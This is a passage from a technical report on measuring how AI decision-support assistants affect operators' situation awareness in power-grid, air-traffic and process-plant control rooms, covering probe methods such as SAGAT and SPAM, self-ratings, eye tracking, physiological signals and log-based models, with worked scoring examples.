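Klein's slides, which deal largely with intelligence analysis, list evaluating analysts by forecasting accuracy among the misguided ways to improve anticipatory thinking. The Brier score does have a related weakness, because it gives a line serving a few farms the same weight as one whose loss could black out a city. Evaluators can choose events that matter or weight them by their consequences, and they can test preparation separately. Forecasts are still needed when an assistant's purpose is to help people foresee overloads, because the evaluator needs to know if operators foresee them less well after the assistant is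 introduced.

### When the operator prevents the event

Another measure uses what operators do, without asking them anything:

Share of early actions = corrective actions before an alarm ÷ all corrective actions

Operators can raise this share by switching constantly, whether or not the grid needs it. The share also depends on the alarm settings. If the company moves the alarm from 90% of a line's limit to 100%, more actions will come before the alarm even if the operators work as before. An operator who carries out every recommendation immediately could reach a share of 100% without understanding any of them.

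Early action also distorts the other measures. Suppose the assisted operator opens the coupler at 13:10 and line 1 stays within its limit. The log shows no overload at 14:00, so the warning counts as a false alarm and there is no overload from which to calculate a lead time. The squared error of the 0.8 forecast for line 1 is 0.64 instead of 0.04, which raises the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.337. The operator acted correctly but scores much worse than a colleague who made the same forecast and let the line overload.

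To correct this, the evaluator reruns the simulation from a state saved just before 13:10, with the same demand, weather and equipment faults but with the coupler left closed. If line 1 overloads at 14:00 in the rerun, the warning was correct and the lead time is 85 minutes. If it does not, opening the coupler was unnecessary, though it may still have been a sensible precaution. To match the rerun, the evaluator has to ask the operator, "How likely is an overload if nobody acts?" Without "if nobody acts", an operator who already plans to open the coupler could correctly answer "very unlikely".

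Reruns get harder when one action leads to another. After opening the coupler, the operator may reconnect a line that would otherwise have stayed out of service. Removing only the first action then creates a situation that no operator would have produced, so the evaluator may also have to remove the later actions that depended on it. In air traffic control, a rerun also needs assumptions about what the pilots would have done without the instruction. Where chance plays a part, the evaluator needs more than one rerun. If line 1 overloads in 70 of 100 reruns, a forecast that gave the overload a probability of 0.8 was reasonable, whether or not the line overloaded in any single run.

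Events in a live control room cannot be rerun. Engineers can put the recorded data through a model of the grid, but the result is only as accurate as the model. GridOptions already makes a similar calculation in advance when it shows the default strategy of leaving all couplers closed. This is useful to the operator, but it also lets them read the answer to "what if nobody acts?" on the screen.

### Reading a forecast or making one

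The assisted operator logged the warning five minutes after the assistant's forecast appeared. The forecast may have prompted the operator to check the flows and understand why line 1 was in trouble, or the operator may have just copied it. Neither the lead time of 85 minutes nor the Brier score shows which happened.

Many displays make predictions that operators would otherwise have to make themselves. *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* describes a screen on which operators try out a control action and see the predicted response of the furnace. Davison and Hansman mention a tool that projects a "ghost" of an aircraft onto a converging flight path, so that the controller can see how the two will fit together. Lini and colleagues call the problem a paradox, because operators need help with anticipation when their own picture of the situation is too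 limited, but automatic help gives them the picture they were supposed to form. They conclude that added information should help operators complete their picture without replacing it.

Operators can answer from memory of a forecast they have just read, even though SAGAT blanks the displays before questioning them. SPAM leaves the displays visible, so they can look the forecast up.

An operator who has read and believed a correct forecast still knows something true about the next two hours and has time to act on it. That supports the claim that operators are better informed while the assistant is working. An evaluator needs separate evidence that they can anticipate by themselves, which matters when the assistant fails or is wrong.

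One way to get it is to record the operator's forecast before the advice appears and again afterwards. In the assisted trial, this could produce the following results:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator at 12:25, before the advice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| Assistant at 12:30 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.170 |
| Operator at 12:35, after the advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.137 |
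| What happens if nobody acts | Overload | No overload | No overload | |

The operator's own forecast scored 0.217, so the advice contributed a good deal to the score of 0.137. Most of the improvement came from line 1. On line 2, the operator followed the assistant part of the way in the wrong direction. *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison of operators' predictions with outcomes as a training function for an assistant. Evaluators could also use the records from that function.

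However, the early question can change what it measures. Having to commit to a forecast makes some operators think about the lines before they see the advice, which they might not do on an ordinary shift. Others may make little effort because they know help is coming in five minutes. Some assisted trials should therefore leave the early question out.

Questions about what the assistant doesn't forecast avoid this problem. If the assistant forecasts line loadings but not voltages, the evaluator can ask which substation will have the lowest voltage at 14:00. Operators have to work that out from the rest of the display. If they do worse on these questions with the assistant than without it, the assistant may be drawing their attention away from what it doesn't forecast. If they do better, it may have given them more time to watch the rest of the grid. The evaluator has to ask the same questions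 in the unaided trials, because voltages may be harder to predict than loadings.

Giving the operator a wrong forecast is a more direct test. Suppose the evaluator changes the scenario so that line 3 will overload because a parallel line is out for maintenance. The assistant's maintenance list is out of date, so it still gives line 3 a 0.1 probability of overloading. An operator who repeats that figure gets a penalty of 0.81, while one who notices the outage and says 0.7 gets 0.09. The test is fair only if the outage is visible somewhere on the displays. It also needs trials with correct forecasts, because an operator who distrusts all advice would pass the wrong-forecast trial without understanding the situation. If wrong forecasts are too frequent, operators will distrust the assistant more than they would at work.

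Unaided trials show most directly what operators can foresee on their own, and repeating them over time can reveal a loss of skill. If an operator foresaw the problem 35 minutes ahead in the first unaided trial but only 20 minutes ahead after several months with the assistant, that would be ten minutes too late to open the coupler.

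## Measuring awareness by asking questions during the task

Forecast scores measure only level 3 of situation awareness (SA), but an operator also has to know what is happening now (level 1) and what it means (level 2). Evaluators can test all three levels by asking questions, called probes, during a simulated shift and checking the answers against the simulator. SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) freezes the simulation and blanks the displays. SPAM (the Situation Present Assessment Method) leaves the simulation running and the displays on, and usually scores response time as well as accuracy.

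### SAGAT: stopping the simulation

The evaluator starts from the list of things the operator has to know, which goal-directed task analysis supplies, and turns each item into a question with a checkable answer. "Do you have a good overview of the grid?" won't do, because the simulator has no answer to compare it with. On the congested Dutch day from the first section, a freeze at 16:00 could include these questions:

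| Level | Question | Answer in the simulator | Accepted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How full would the fullest line be after the worst single fault now? | 102% | 99% to 105% |
| 2 | Is a line overloaded already, or only if a fault occurs? | Only if a fault occurs | Exact answer |
| 3 | How full would that line be at 19:00 if nobody acts? | 142% | 132% to 152% |

The ranges in the last column are tolerance bands. An operator who answers 138% for 19:00 would take the same precautions as one who answers 142%, so both answers should count as correct. A band of 40 percentage points either side would also accept 103%, roughly the answer an operator would get by merely extending the afternoon trend. The evaluator therefore has to determine which errors would change the operator's decision and set the bands before the trial.

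*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi, 2026) collects the published advice on when to freeze the simulation for questions. The first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes into a trial, so that the operator has time to form a picture of the situation. Later freezes should follow at random, three to six minutes apart, so that nobody can memorise the screen just before one. Each scenario needs at least two or three freezes of no more than two minutes, with about 10 to 15 questions per freeze. Operators should complete three to five training trials before the scores count. These intervals suit air traffic better than a power grid, where little may change in six minutes, so a grid evaluator may need longer scenarios or a simulator that skips ahead.

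During the freeze, the evaluator has to hide everything that could supply an answer, including the assistant's screen. After the operator answers, the displays return and the simulation continues from the same state.

The method requires a simulator that can freeze for everyone at once. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues reviewed 17 measures for use with command teams spread over several sites and judged existing techniques inadequate for that purpose. Freezes may be impossible in field exercises and cannot be used in a live control room.

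### From answers to a score

Suppose an operator answers 24 questions with four options each and gets 18 right. The raw score is 75%, but some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If the operator knew K answers and guessed the others at random, the expected number of correct answers would be K + (24 − K)/4. This equals 18 when K is 16, so the corrected score is 16 out of 24, or 67%. In general:

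Corrected score = (p − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

Here p is the share of correct answers and m is the number of options. With yes-or-no questions, the same raw score of 75% becomes 50%, so the correction matters most when an evaluator compares questions with different numbers of options. The formula assumes blind guessing, so it removes too little when an operator can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the rest.

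A score from 24 answers is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the raw 75% is roughly 55% to 88%, even if the answers are independent. Evaluators therefore need many answers, from several operators, before they can attribute a difference of a few points to an assistant.

The total can hide what the assistant has changed. Suppose half of the 24 questions concern line loadings, which the assistant forecasts, and half concern voltages, which it doesn't. In this invented example, each cell shows how many of four questions the operator answered correctly:

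| Trial and topic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, line loadings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Unaided, voltages | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Assisted, line loadings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Assisted, voltages | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 12 |

Both trials produce 18 correct answers. Counting them by level alone gives 8, 6 and 4 without the assistant and 7, 6 and 5 with it, which looks like a slight shift from perception to projection. Only the full table shows that the operator knows more about loadings and less about voltages with the assistant. With four questions per cell, these differences could easily be due to chance, so an evaluator would pool many operators' answers within each cell.

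An air traffic control experiment gives another reason to separate questions about the present from questions about the future. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested 12 instructors who averaged almost 19 years in the profession. They counted the control actions each instructor still had to carry out when a scenario ended; fewer meant more efficient work. In the scenario with SAGAT freezes, instructors who answered more questions about the future had fewer actions left, but those who answered more about the present had more. Four instructors who did well only on the present had an average of 24 actions left, compared with eight for the two who did well only on the future.

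Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers may attend to the present at the expense of the future. The groups were very small and each instructor answered only three questions of each type, so the result needs confirmation. An expert's ratings of the same instructors did not show this trade-off. Still, if awareness of the present does compete with anticipation of the future, an assistant that draws attention to current readings could raise the operator's total score while leaving the operator less prepared for what comes next.

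### SPAM: asking while the work continues

In the same experiment, the instructors worked a scenario with SPAM, which Durso and colleagues had developed a few years earlier. The controller's telephone line signalled a call, and once the controller answered, an experimenter read out a question, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and started a timer. The instructors took almost ten seconds to answer the call and about four more to answer the question.

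The separate call lets controllers finish an urgent instruction before they take a question. The time they take to accept the call is often used as a rough measure of workload, while the time from question to answer is the awareness score. Because the displays are visible, most answers are correct, so accuracy alone distinguishes poorly between operators. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows exactly where to find it, replies faster than someone who has to search. Knowing where information is therefore improves a SPAM score, which makes the method suitable for people such as the landing pilots with their speed bugs.

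Response times are hard to interpret. A fast wrong answer should not count as good awareness, so evaluators usually time only correct answers. But an operator who gets only the easy questions right will then have an excellent average time, so evaluators have to report accuracy alongside it. The time taken to accept the call is also ambiguous. In Durso and colleagues' experiment, the controllers who took longest to accept the call had caught more of the errors that the researchers had planted in an earlier team scenario. They may have been slow because they were reluctant to look away from the traffic.

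Endsley, who developed SAGAT, objects that operators can put off a SPAM question until a quiet moment. The evaluator then learns little about their awareness when they are busy, which may be when the assistant makes the most difference. An assistant's forecast also distorts the response times. An operator can read the forecast loading for 19:00 from the screen and answer in two seconds without having thought about the evening beforehand.

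### Versions for process plants and air traffic

SACRI, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory, adapts SAGAT to nuclear and other process plants. Plant operators watch hundreds of values. Few operators need to remember that a tank's level is at 61.3%, but they do need to know that it has been falling for ten minutes. Researchers using SACRI therefore freeze the simulation and ask operators how a value compares with the recent past or with normal operation, and how it will develop over the next few minutes.

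The scoring uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to notice changes from the tendency to report them. Suppose 20 questions ask whether a value has changed, and only two of the values have. An operator who notices nothing and answers "no change" every time gets 90% correct. Signal detection scoring instead uses the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (F), as for overload warnings but with value changes as the events. Both rates are zero for this operator, which shows that they detected neither change.

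A common way to combine the rates, when H is at least as high as F, is the index A′:

A′ = 0.5 + [(H − F)(1 + H − F)] ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

A value of 0.5 means that the operator cannot tell changing values from steady ones, and 1 means perfect discrimination. In a busier freeze with eight changing and 12 steady values, an operator who reports six of the changes and raises three false alarms has H = 0.75 and F = 0.25, which gives an A′ of 0.83. If another operator also reports six of the changes but raises nine false alarms, H and F are both 0.75 and A′ falls to 0.5. A′ is useful for testing an assistant that issues warnings, because frequent warnings could make operators readier to say that something has changed without making them better at noticing what has.

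Few studies have tested SACRI itself. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in 75% of cases, but that figure comes from only four studies.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, developed SASHA for its work on automation in control centres. SASHA combines live questions in the style of SPAM with a questionnaire after the run. An air traffic expert asks the live questions, for instance which aircraft the controller will have to transfer next, and grades both the answer and the time taken. These questions can sound like ordinary requests from a colleague, which makes them less disruptive than a quiz. However, if the expert chooses questions to suit the traffic at the time, they will differ between runs with and without the assistant, which weakens the comparison. An evaluator comparing the two conditions should script the questions and,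 where possible, use graders who do not know whether the controller had the assistant.

### How well SAGAT and SPAM detect a difference

Most of the evidence comes from Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, which examined whether the methods are sensitive and whether they predict performance. Sensitivity here means the share of studies in which a method found a difference the researchers expected from theory, for example between two displays or between experts and novices. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.5% for SAGAT, across 152 studies, and 64% for SPAM. Sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes, an adequate sample and separate analysis of levels or questions.

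The often-quoted figures of 94% and 64% therefore compare SAGAT at its best with SPAM. The counting also favours methods that produce many scores, because a study counted as a success if at least one result was significant, as Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. If an evaluator analyses ten unrelated questions separately and the assistant has no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Evaluators should still analyse questions separately, since a total can conceal real changes, but they should name the most important questions in advance and correct for the number of tests.

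Endsley concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 and 0.41. Bakdash and colleagues show that these averages include only results that were at least marginally significant. When they analysed all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average across methods fell from 0.46 to 0.29. SA then accounts for about 8% of the variance in performance instead of 21%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned further results without giving the numbers, usually because they were not significant. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a separate 2026 meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance.

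A modest correlation between probe scores and performance does not invalidate the method, because good awareness does not guarantee a good result. But an evaluator cannot predict blackouts or collisions from an assistant's effect on probe scores alone, and needs to test performance separately.

Moens and colleagues drew on 14 systematic reviews, which covered more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice because it has the strongest evidence of validity, but note that it is awkward to use. All the favourable validity evidence they rely on comes from two reviews by SAGAT's developer, although many other researchers carried out the underlying studies. Evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores is also limited. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently different questions rank people, ranged from 0.37 to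 0.72. Low values are partly expected if the questions cover separate topics, but they are another reason not to rank individual operators by a single total.

### Memory, interruption and extra work

Critics of SAGAT have long argued that blanking the screens makes it a test of memory. The three questions from 16:00 all rely on recall, and an operator who understood the grid perfectly could still forget the 102%. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. But that finding does not justify asking operators to recall readings that would stay on display after the assistant failed. Relying on memory is useful for questions about the assistant's forecasts, because what the operator can recall at a freeze is close to what would be left after a failure.

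SPAM avoids the memory problem but adds work. Moens and colleagues cite Endsley's finding that six of 15 SPAM studies showed worse performance or higher workload, whereas none of 11 SAGAT studies did. The contrast is informative, but a small study that finds no significant harm does not rule it out. Participants have also complained that SAGAT's freezes disrupt their work.

A freeze may still alter awareness even if performance is unchanged. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in 1995 that questions can act as cues, reminding people of things they would not otherwise have thought of. After the question about 19:00, an operator knows that this time may matter and may well check the evening forecast when the displays return. If so, the next freeze will record awareness that the previous one helped to create.

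### Experts who fail the questions

Experienced operators may also know things that they cannot put into words. In *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?*, Lo, Sehic and colleagues (2016) tested Dutch train traffic controllers in a simulator, nine in a pilot study and 20 in the main study. The controllers had fairly low SAGAT scores, and those with more experience scored lower. The controllers also did worse on perception than on comprehension, although comprehension builds on perception in the three-level model. Lo and colleagues take this combination as a sign of implicit awareness, quick and intuitive knowledge that explicit questions do not capture.

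The low scores in the pilot study could have other explanations. *Gaming Simulation and Human Factors in Complex Socio-Technical Systems* (Lo, 2020) reports that each session had three freezes, with seven or eight questions per freeze. The questions included which track train 13828 would arrive on at Zwolle station and how many tracks would be free at 07:46. A controller who can look up a track number may have no reason to memorise it. Software also set the planned routes, and the delays were too minor to require much intervention, so the controllers mostly monitored. Low scores after such a quiet session could come from ordinary disengagement.

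The link with performance does not settle the matter either. In both studies, SAGAT scores correlated with some performance indicators, such as punctuality, and Lo and colleagues count this as evidence for implicit awareness. But if controllers who answer more questions correctly also run the trains better, the questions must measure some relevant knowledge. Hard questions about relevant things would also produce low scores and positive correlations.

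An evaluator can't choose between these explanations from SAGAT alone. A better test would let the controller act. For example, the evaluator could send two trains towards the same platform, prevent the software from rerouting either one, and record whether the controller does so in time. Controllers who act correctly but fail the SAGAT question about the same conflict have a form of knowledge that the question didn't detect. If they fail both, the low score reflects a real problem.

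Until someone runs such tests, low scores should not count as proof that experienced staff are incompetent. The problem affects comparisons between assisted and unaided trials less, because the same controller brings the same experience to both. The assistant could still distort the comparison if it changes how much controllers can put into words. For instance, written explanations might give them phrases to use in their answers without improving their control of the trains.

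### When questions keep the operator awake

Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), at Delft University of Technology, deliberately used probes to influence operators. *Situation Awareness Prompts* describes their Task Engagement Tool, a window next to a radar screen that asks controllers questions while an automated system handles all the traffic. The questions were meant to keep controllers mentally involved so that they could take over if the automation failed.

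Eight staff members and students, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated traffic. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared and stayed open for 30 seconds. In some runs, the questions covered perception and comprehension, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. In others, they covered comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. The automation failed after 7 or 29 minutes, and participants then had to control the traffic themselves.

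Participants reported a smaller jump in workload after the failure when they had been answering the higher-level questions, particularly after the long period of supervision, but they did not control the traffic any better. Kim and colleagues did not include runs without questions, so they cannot say whether asking questions is better than asking none. They also did not measure awareness separately. They found that the type of question can change how operators experience a takeover, so an evaluator who uses similar questions to measure awareness should expect some effect on that experience.

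The questions could make an assistant look better than it is. Operators without an assistant already have to follow the process to control it, so the questions may add little to their awareness. Operators with an assistant may have stopped following the process closely, and a question about the next ten minutes could draw their attention back to it. If so, the questions help the assisted group more and hide part of the harm that would occur on an ordinary shift, when nobody asks them.

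Some runs in each condition should therefore contain no questions until the end. The evaluator can then compare how operators handle the same planted failure with and without earlier questions. If assisted operators cope well only in the runs with earlier questions, the questions were helping them. The questions might then be worth keeping as a training aid, the use Kim and colleagues suggest after finding the tool too distracting for professional control rooms.

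### Writing probes for an assistant

The questions need identical wording in the assisted and unaided trials. "How full will the fullest line be at 19:00 if nobody acts?" works in both, while "What loading does the assistant predict for 19:00?" works only in the assisted trials and tests something else. In a Turin study of an assistant on a simulated chemical plant, the probes differed between conditions, which makes the conditions harder to compare.

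Operators who take part in both conditions will recognise a question they have already answered. The evaluator can prepare two equally difficult scenarios, each with its own matching questions, and have half the operators use the assistant in the first scenario and the other half in the second. Kim and colleagues made a second version of their airspace by rotating the map 180 degrees and renaming the aircraft and waypoints. The routes and conflicts stayed the same but were harder to recognise. Someone who has worked on the real Dutch grid for 20 years would still recognise a rotated map, so grid evaluators would have to look for two real days with similar problems.

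The freezes must also come at the same times in both conditions. The evaluator can draw random times once and use them for both, without revealing them to the operators. Even then, the operators' actions can make the situations differ. If an assisted operator opens a coupler at 17:00 and an unaided one does not, the two grids will differ at an 18:00 freeze. One has a worst-case loading of 129% shown in red, while the other may have no value that stands out. Scoring each answer against its own run makes the marking fair, but a question about the worst-case loading is easier when the value stands out in red. Some freezes should therefore come before the operator can act on the advice, and some later questions should concern parts of the grid that the action barely affects.

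Before the trials, the evaluator should check the assistant's screens and mark every question whose answer appears there. These questions test whether operators take in what the assistant displays. The comparison should also include questions that the advice does not answer, such as what would happen if a second line failed during the switching. The evaluator should score the two sets separately in both conditions, as in the table of loadings and voltages.

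Questions about the assistant itself belong in a third score, and they can reveal information about the process. If the evaluator asks whether the assistant's forecast includes a line that went out of service an hour ago, the operator learns of the outage from the question and may answer the remaining questions about the grid correctly for that reason. It is safest to ask about the assistant in the last freeze of the scenario, after all the questions about the process.

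These measurements depend on operators understanding the questions. Kim and colleagues' participants found some of the higher-level questions unclear and guessed, which made the number of correct answers useless as a measure of awareness. A trial run with a few operators who will not take part in the study can catch unclear questions and questions that everyone or nobody gets right. Moens and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their questions, since a reader who sees only "75% correct" cannot judge whether the operators knew that a line would overload at 19:00 or only remembered its name.

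## Ratings, eye movements, body signals and control logs

Asking operators questions during a task can change the awareness being measured, and evaluators cannot pause live operations to ask them. They therefore also use measures that don't require questions during work, such as questionnaires after the shift, eye trackers, heart monitors and control system logs. Most of these measure something related to situation awareness (SA), such as effort, attention or success. An AI assistant can change any of those without changing what the operator knows.

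### SART: operators rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after a trial. The usual version has ten items on a seven-point scale. Three items cover the demands on the operator's attention, such as how complex and changeable the situation was. Four cover the supply of attention, such as how hard the operator concentrated, and three cover understanding. *Identifying Cognitive Mechanism Underlying Situation Awareness of Pilots' Unsafe Behaviors*, a study of ship's pilots at a Shanghai port, gives the formula:

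SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a grid operator's ratings after an unaided trial add up to 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 14 − (15 − 18) = 17. In the assisted trial, the operator no longer has to search for switching plans, so the task feels easier and the demand rating falls to 11. The score rises to 14 − (11 − 18) = 21, although understanding is still 14. Even if understanding had fallen to 12, the score would have been 19, which is still higher than in the unaided trial, and anyone who saw only the totals would conclude that the assistant had improved awareness.

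The same thing happened in reverse in a flight simulator. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours scored an average of 21.5 when they only had to fly and 18.0 when they also had a second task. Most of this apparent loss of awareness was a change in how busy the pilots felt. Demand rose by 4.4 points and supply by 1.6, which together account for 2.8 of the 3.5 points lost. Understanding fell by only about 0.7 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

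In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) review measures for military tests and note the frequent criticism that SART largely measures workload. They cite meta-analyses in which SART predicted performance only weakly and did not predict scores on probes.

In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles. In a task like that, a workload rating gives at least a rough idea of when operators are losing track of the situation. An assistant can break this link if it reduces workload by taking over the work that kept the operator informed. Awareness and workload then fall together, and the SART score may rise. Evaluators who use SART should therefore report its three parts separately.

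### Confidence, and what an observer can see

Even the items on understanding measure only what operators think they know, so they miss gaps that operators are unaware of. The grid operator who accepted a plan because its row contained no red might sincerely give their own understanding the highest rating.

*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)* measured confidence and awareness in nurses who decide which patients need treatment first. Half of the 40 nurses were very or extremely confident, but only four (10%) got a good SAGAT score. That share is low partly because a good score required all four parts of the test to be correct. Between 50% and 68% of the nurses passed each part, so about 11% would pass all four if the parts were independent. The totals don't show whether the confident nurses were the ones who made the mistakes.

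An evaluator can ask operators how sure they are of each answer to a probe. An operator who is certain that the loading at 19:00 will be 105%, when it will be 142%, is in more danger than one who is only guessing 105%, because the one who is guessing will probably check. An assistant that made operators surer of their wrong answers would do harm that would not show up in the SART total or the share of correct answers.

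An expert observer can notice gaps in situation awareness that the operator is unaware of. Researchers developed SABARS, a scale for observers, to rate the visible behaviour of infantry platoon leaders in urban combat. Green and colleagues report some evidence that SABARS ratings agree with probe scores and predict performance, but there is little research on observer scales. A version for control rooms would need its own goal-directed task analysis and might not work as well as the original.

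Control rooms also give observers less behavior to rate. A platoon leader gives orders and moves about, while a grid operator may sit still for 20 minutes, and an observer can't tell whether the operator is thinking or daydreaming. An operator who reads the assistant's forecast aloud to a colleague will sound well informed, even without understanding it. Observers who know that the assistant is on may also rate awareness higher because they expect it to be better. Using recordings that don't show the assistant's screen would reduce this bias, though the operators' conversation might still reveal that the assistant was on.

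Green and colleagues also propose scoring the reports that people make anyway. Soldiers must report certain facts to their commanders, and an evaluator who knows the truth can check how many they report, how accurately and how quickly. Nobody has validated the idea yet. In a control room, the shift handover could serve the same purpose. The evaluator would check whether the outgoing operator mentions the overload expected at 19:00 and can explain it. If the assistant writes a summary for the handover, only the explanation is useful evidence.

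### Where the operator looks

A rating after the task also reduces the whole trial to one number. It cannot capture changes from moment to moment (*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*). An eye tracker can capture such changes because it records the direction of the operator's gaze many times a second.

Most gaze measures start from fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Evaluators measure how often and how long the operator looks at each part of the display, and how soon the operator first looks at a part after it changes. They can also analyse the order of fixations and how often the gaze returns to the same places. The tracker also records blinks and pupil size, but these mostly reflect effort, tiredness and the lighting.

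Gaze data is most useful for assessing level 1, perception. If the 102% from the congested Dutch day appears in only one place and the operator never looks there, the operator almost certainly doesn't know it, unless a colleague has mentioned it. But an operator can look at the 102% for three seconds without realising that it describes a fault that hasn't happened. A long fixation may mean careful thought or confusion, and an expert may need only a glance. Gaze can still be related to overall awareness. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* cites work by Argyle and colleagues in which fixations predicted SAGAT scores.

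An assistant makes gaze data harder to compare between trials because it gives operators something else to look at. If they spend a third of their time looking at the assistant's table, they have less time for the grid diagram, but the table may show the same loadings more clearly. The evaluator should record which information operators looked at, wherever it appeared, instead of comparing the time they spent on each screen.

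Researchers in AWARE, a European air traffic project, plan to track controllers' gaze while they work. The project builds on AISA, whose software could follow the traffic but not the controller's attention. The new system would combine eye tracking with a record of how the controller uses the workstation, and compare the controller's attention with its own picture of the traffic. If it detected a loss of awareness, it would help the controller regain it. According to CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, which covers the year to May 2025, the team had updated the system's design and developed test scenarios with controllers. It had not yet run the experiments to collect data, so there was no evidence on how well the detection works.

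An assistant that uses gaze to detect when controllers have lost awareness, and then alerts them, will be difficult to get right. A controller who hasn't looked at two converging aircraft for a minute may already have chosen a solution and be waiting for the right moment. To find out how often the alerts are correct, researchers would have to ask controllers probe questions both when the system detects a loss of awareness and when it doesn't. Gaze would also be a poor measure of the finished assistant, because prompting controllers to look at neglected aircraft will improve their gaze records whether or not they understand more.

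### Heart, skin and brain

Under strain, the heart usually beats faster and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Both signals follow the body's general level of arousal. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp, and the strength of these rhythms changes with alertness and mental effort. All these signals therefore track workload and stress more directly than awareness. Two operators may be equally calm at 16:00, one because they have prepared for the evening's overload and the other because they do not know it is coming.

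The Human Assessment Module from AI4REALNET uses an electrocardiogram and two algorithms, both adjusted to the individual, to estimate the operator's cognitive performance and classify stress. The project intends these estimates to help AI systems in power, rail and air traffic control adapt their level of autonomy without questioning the operator. Its description of the module gives no accuracy figures and does not present either output as a measure of SA. The module might help to decide when an operator needs relief, but lower stress readings in assisted trials would show only that the work had become less stressful, not that SA had improved.

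In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) tested whether body signals can predict situation awareness (SA). Thirty-one participants worked on a simplified cockpit task, watching dials, following a target, changing radio frequencies and managing fuel. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of SA. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, EEG, gaze and blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

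The researchers fitted models to 80% of the data and used them to predict the remaining scores. They measured accuracy with Q², the share of the variation in those scores that a model accounts for. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average every time.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model for all signals | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
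| One model per sensor, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and gaze models only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The signals carry some information, since models fitted to randomly shuffled scores did worse at every level. EEG and gaze were the most useful. But even the best model left more than half of the variation unexplained, and the result for comprehension ranged from 0.00 to 0.29 depending on how the researchers combined the same signals. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough for use during operations. The EEG electrodes took a long time to apply and are sensitive to movement.

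Predictions for a new operator could well be worse. Every participant contributed to both the training and test data, so the models could learn what was typical of each person. Because the researchers averaged each score over three successive freezes, test scores also often shared answers with training scores. Shuffling destroys these connections, so the comparison with shuffled scores cannot show how much they improved the predictions.

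### Predicting errors from control logs

Control systems already log alarms and operator actions, so these data can be collected without wearable sensors. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used such data from a simulated formaldehyde plant to predict whether operators would respond correctly to alarms. They analysed data from 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The inputs included the number of alarms, the number acknowledged, the number of screens opened, the response time, the scenario and the type of support. The best model classified 89.5% of the test cases correctly. It was a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different factors depend on one another.

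For comparison with that figure, a model that always predicted success would be right about 72% of the time, because about 72% of the test cases contained no error. Knowing only the scenario allows a better prediction. Hardly anyone failed in the easiest scenario and about two thirds failed in the hardest, so someone who predicted failure only in the hardest would be right about 82% of the time. Everything else in the model adds perhaps seven percentage points to that.

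Part of that gain may be circular, because the strongest predictor was the number of alarms during the whole run. In the hardest scenario, the researchers defined an error as reaching the alarm for very high reactor temperature, so the count could include the failure it was supposed to predict. A useful early warning would have to rely on the first few minutes of the log.

The target was also the outcome of the run, not SA, so an operator who blindly follows correct advice counts as a success. When Amazu and colleagues added other measures, SART ratings helped to predict errors but SPAM scores did not. People fill in SART after the task, when they may already know that things went badly, so this result doesn't make it the better measure of awareness.

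Individual log entries are ambiguous too. An operator who opens many screens may be checking thoroughly or lost. An assistant that displays the right procedure will reduce the number of procedures operators open, even if their awareness doesn't change. A model trained on logs from unaided operators could therefore misjudge the awareness of operators who use the assistant.

### A model of awareness in nuclear control rooms

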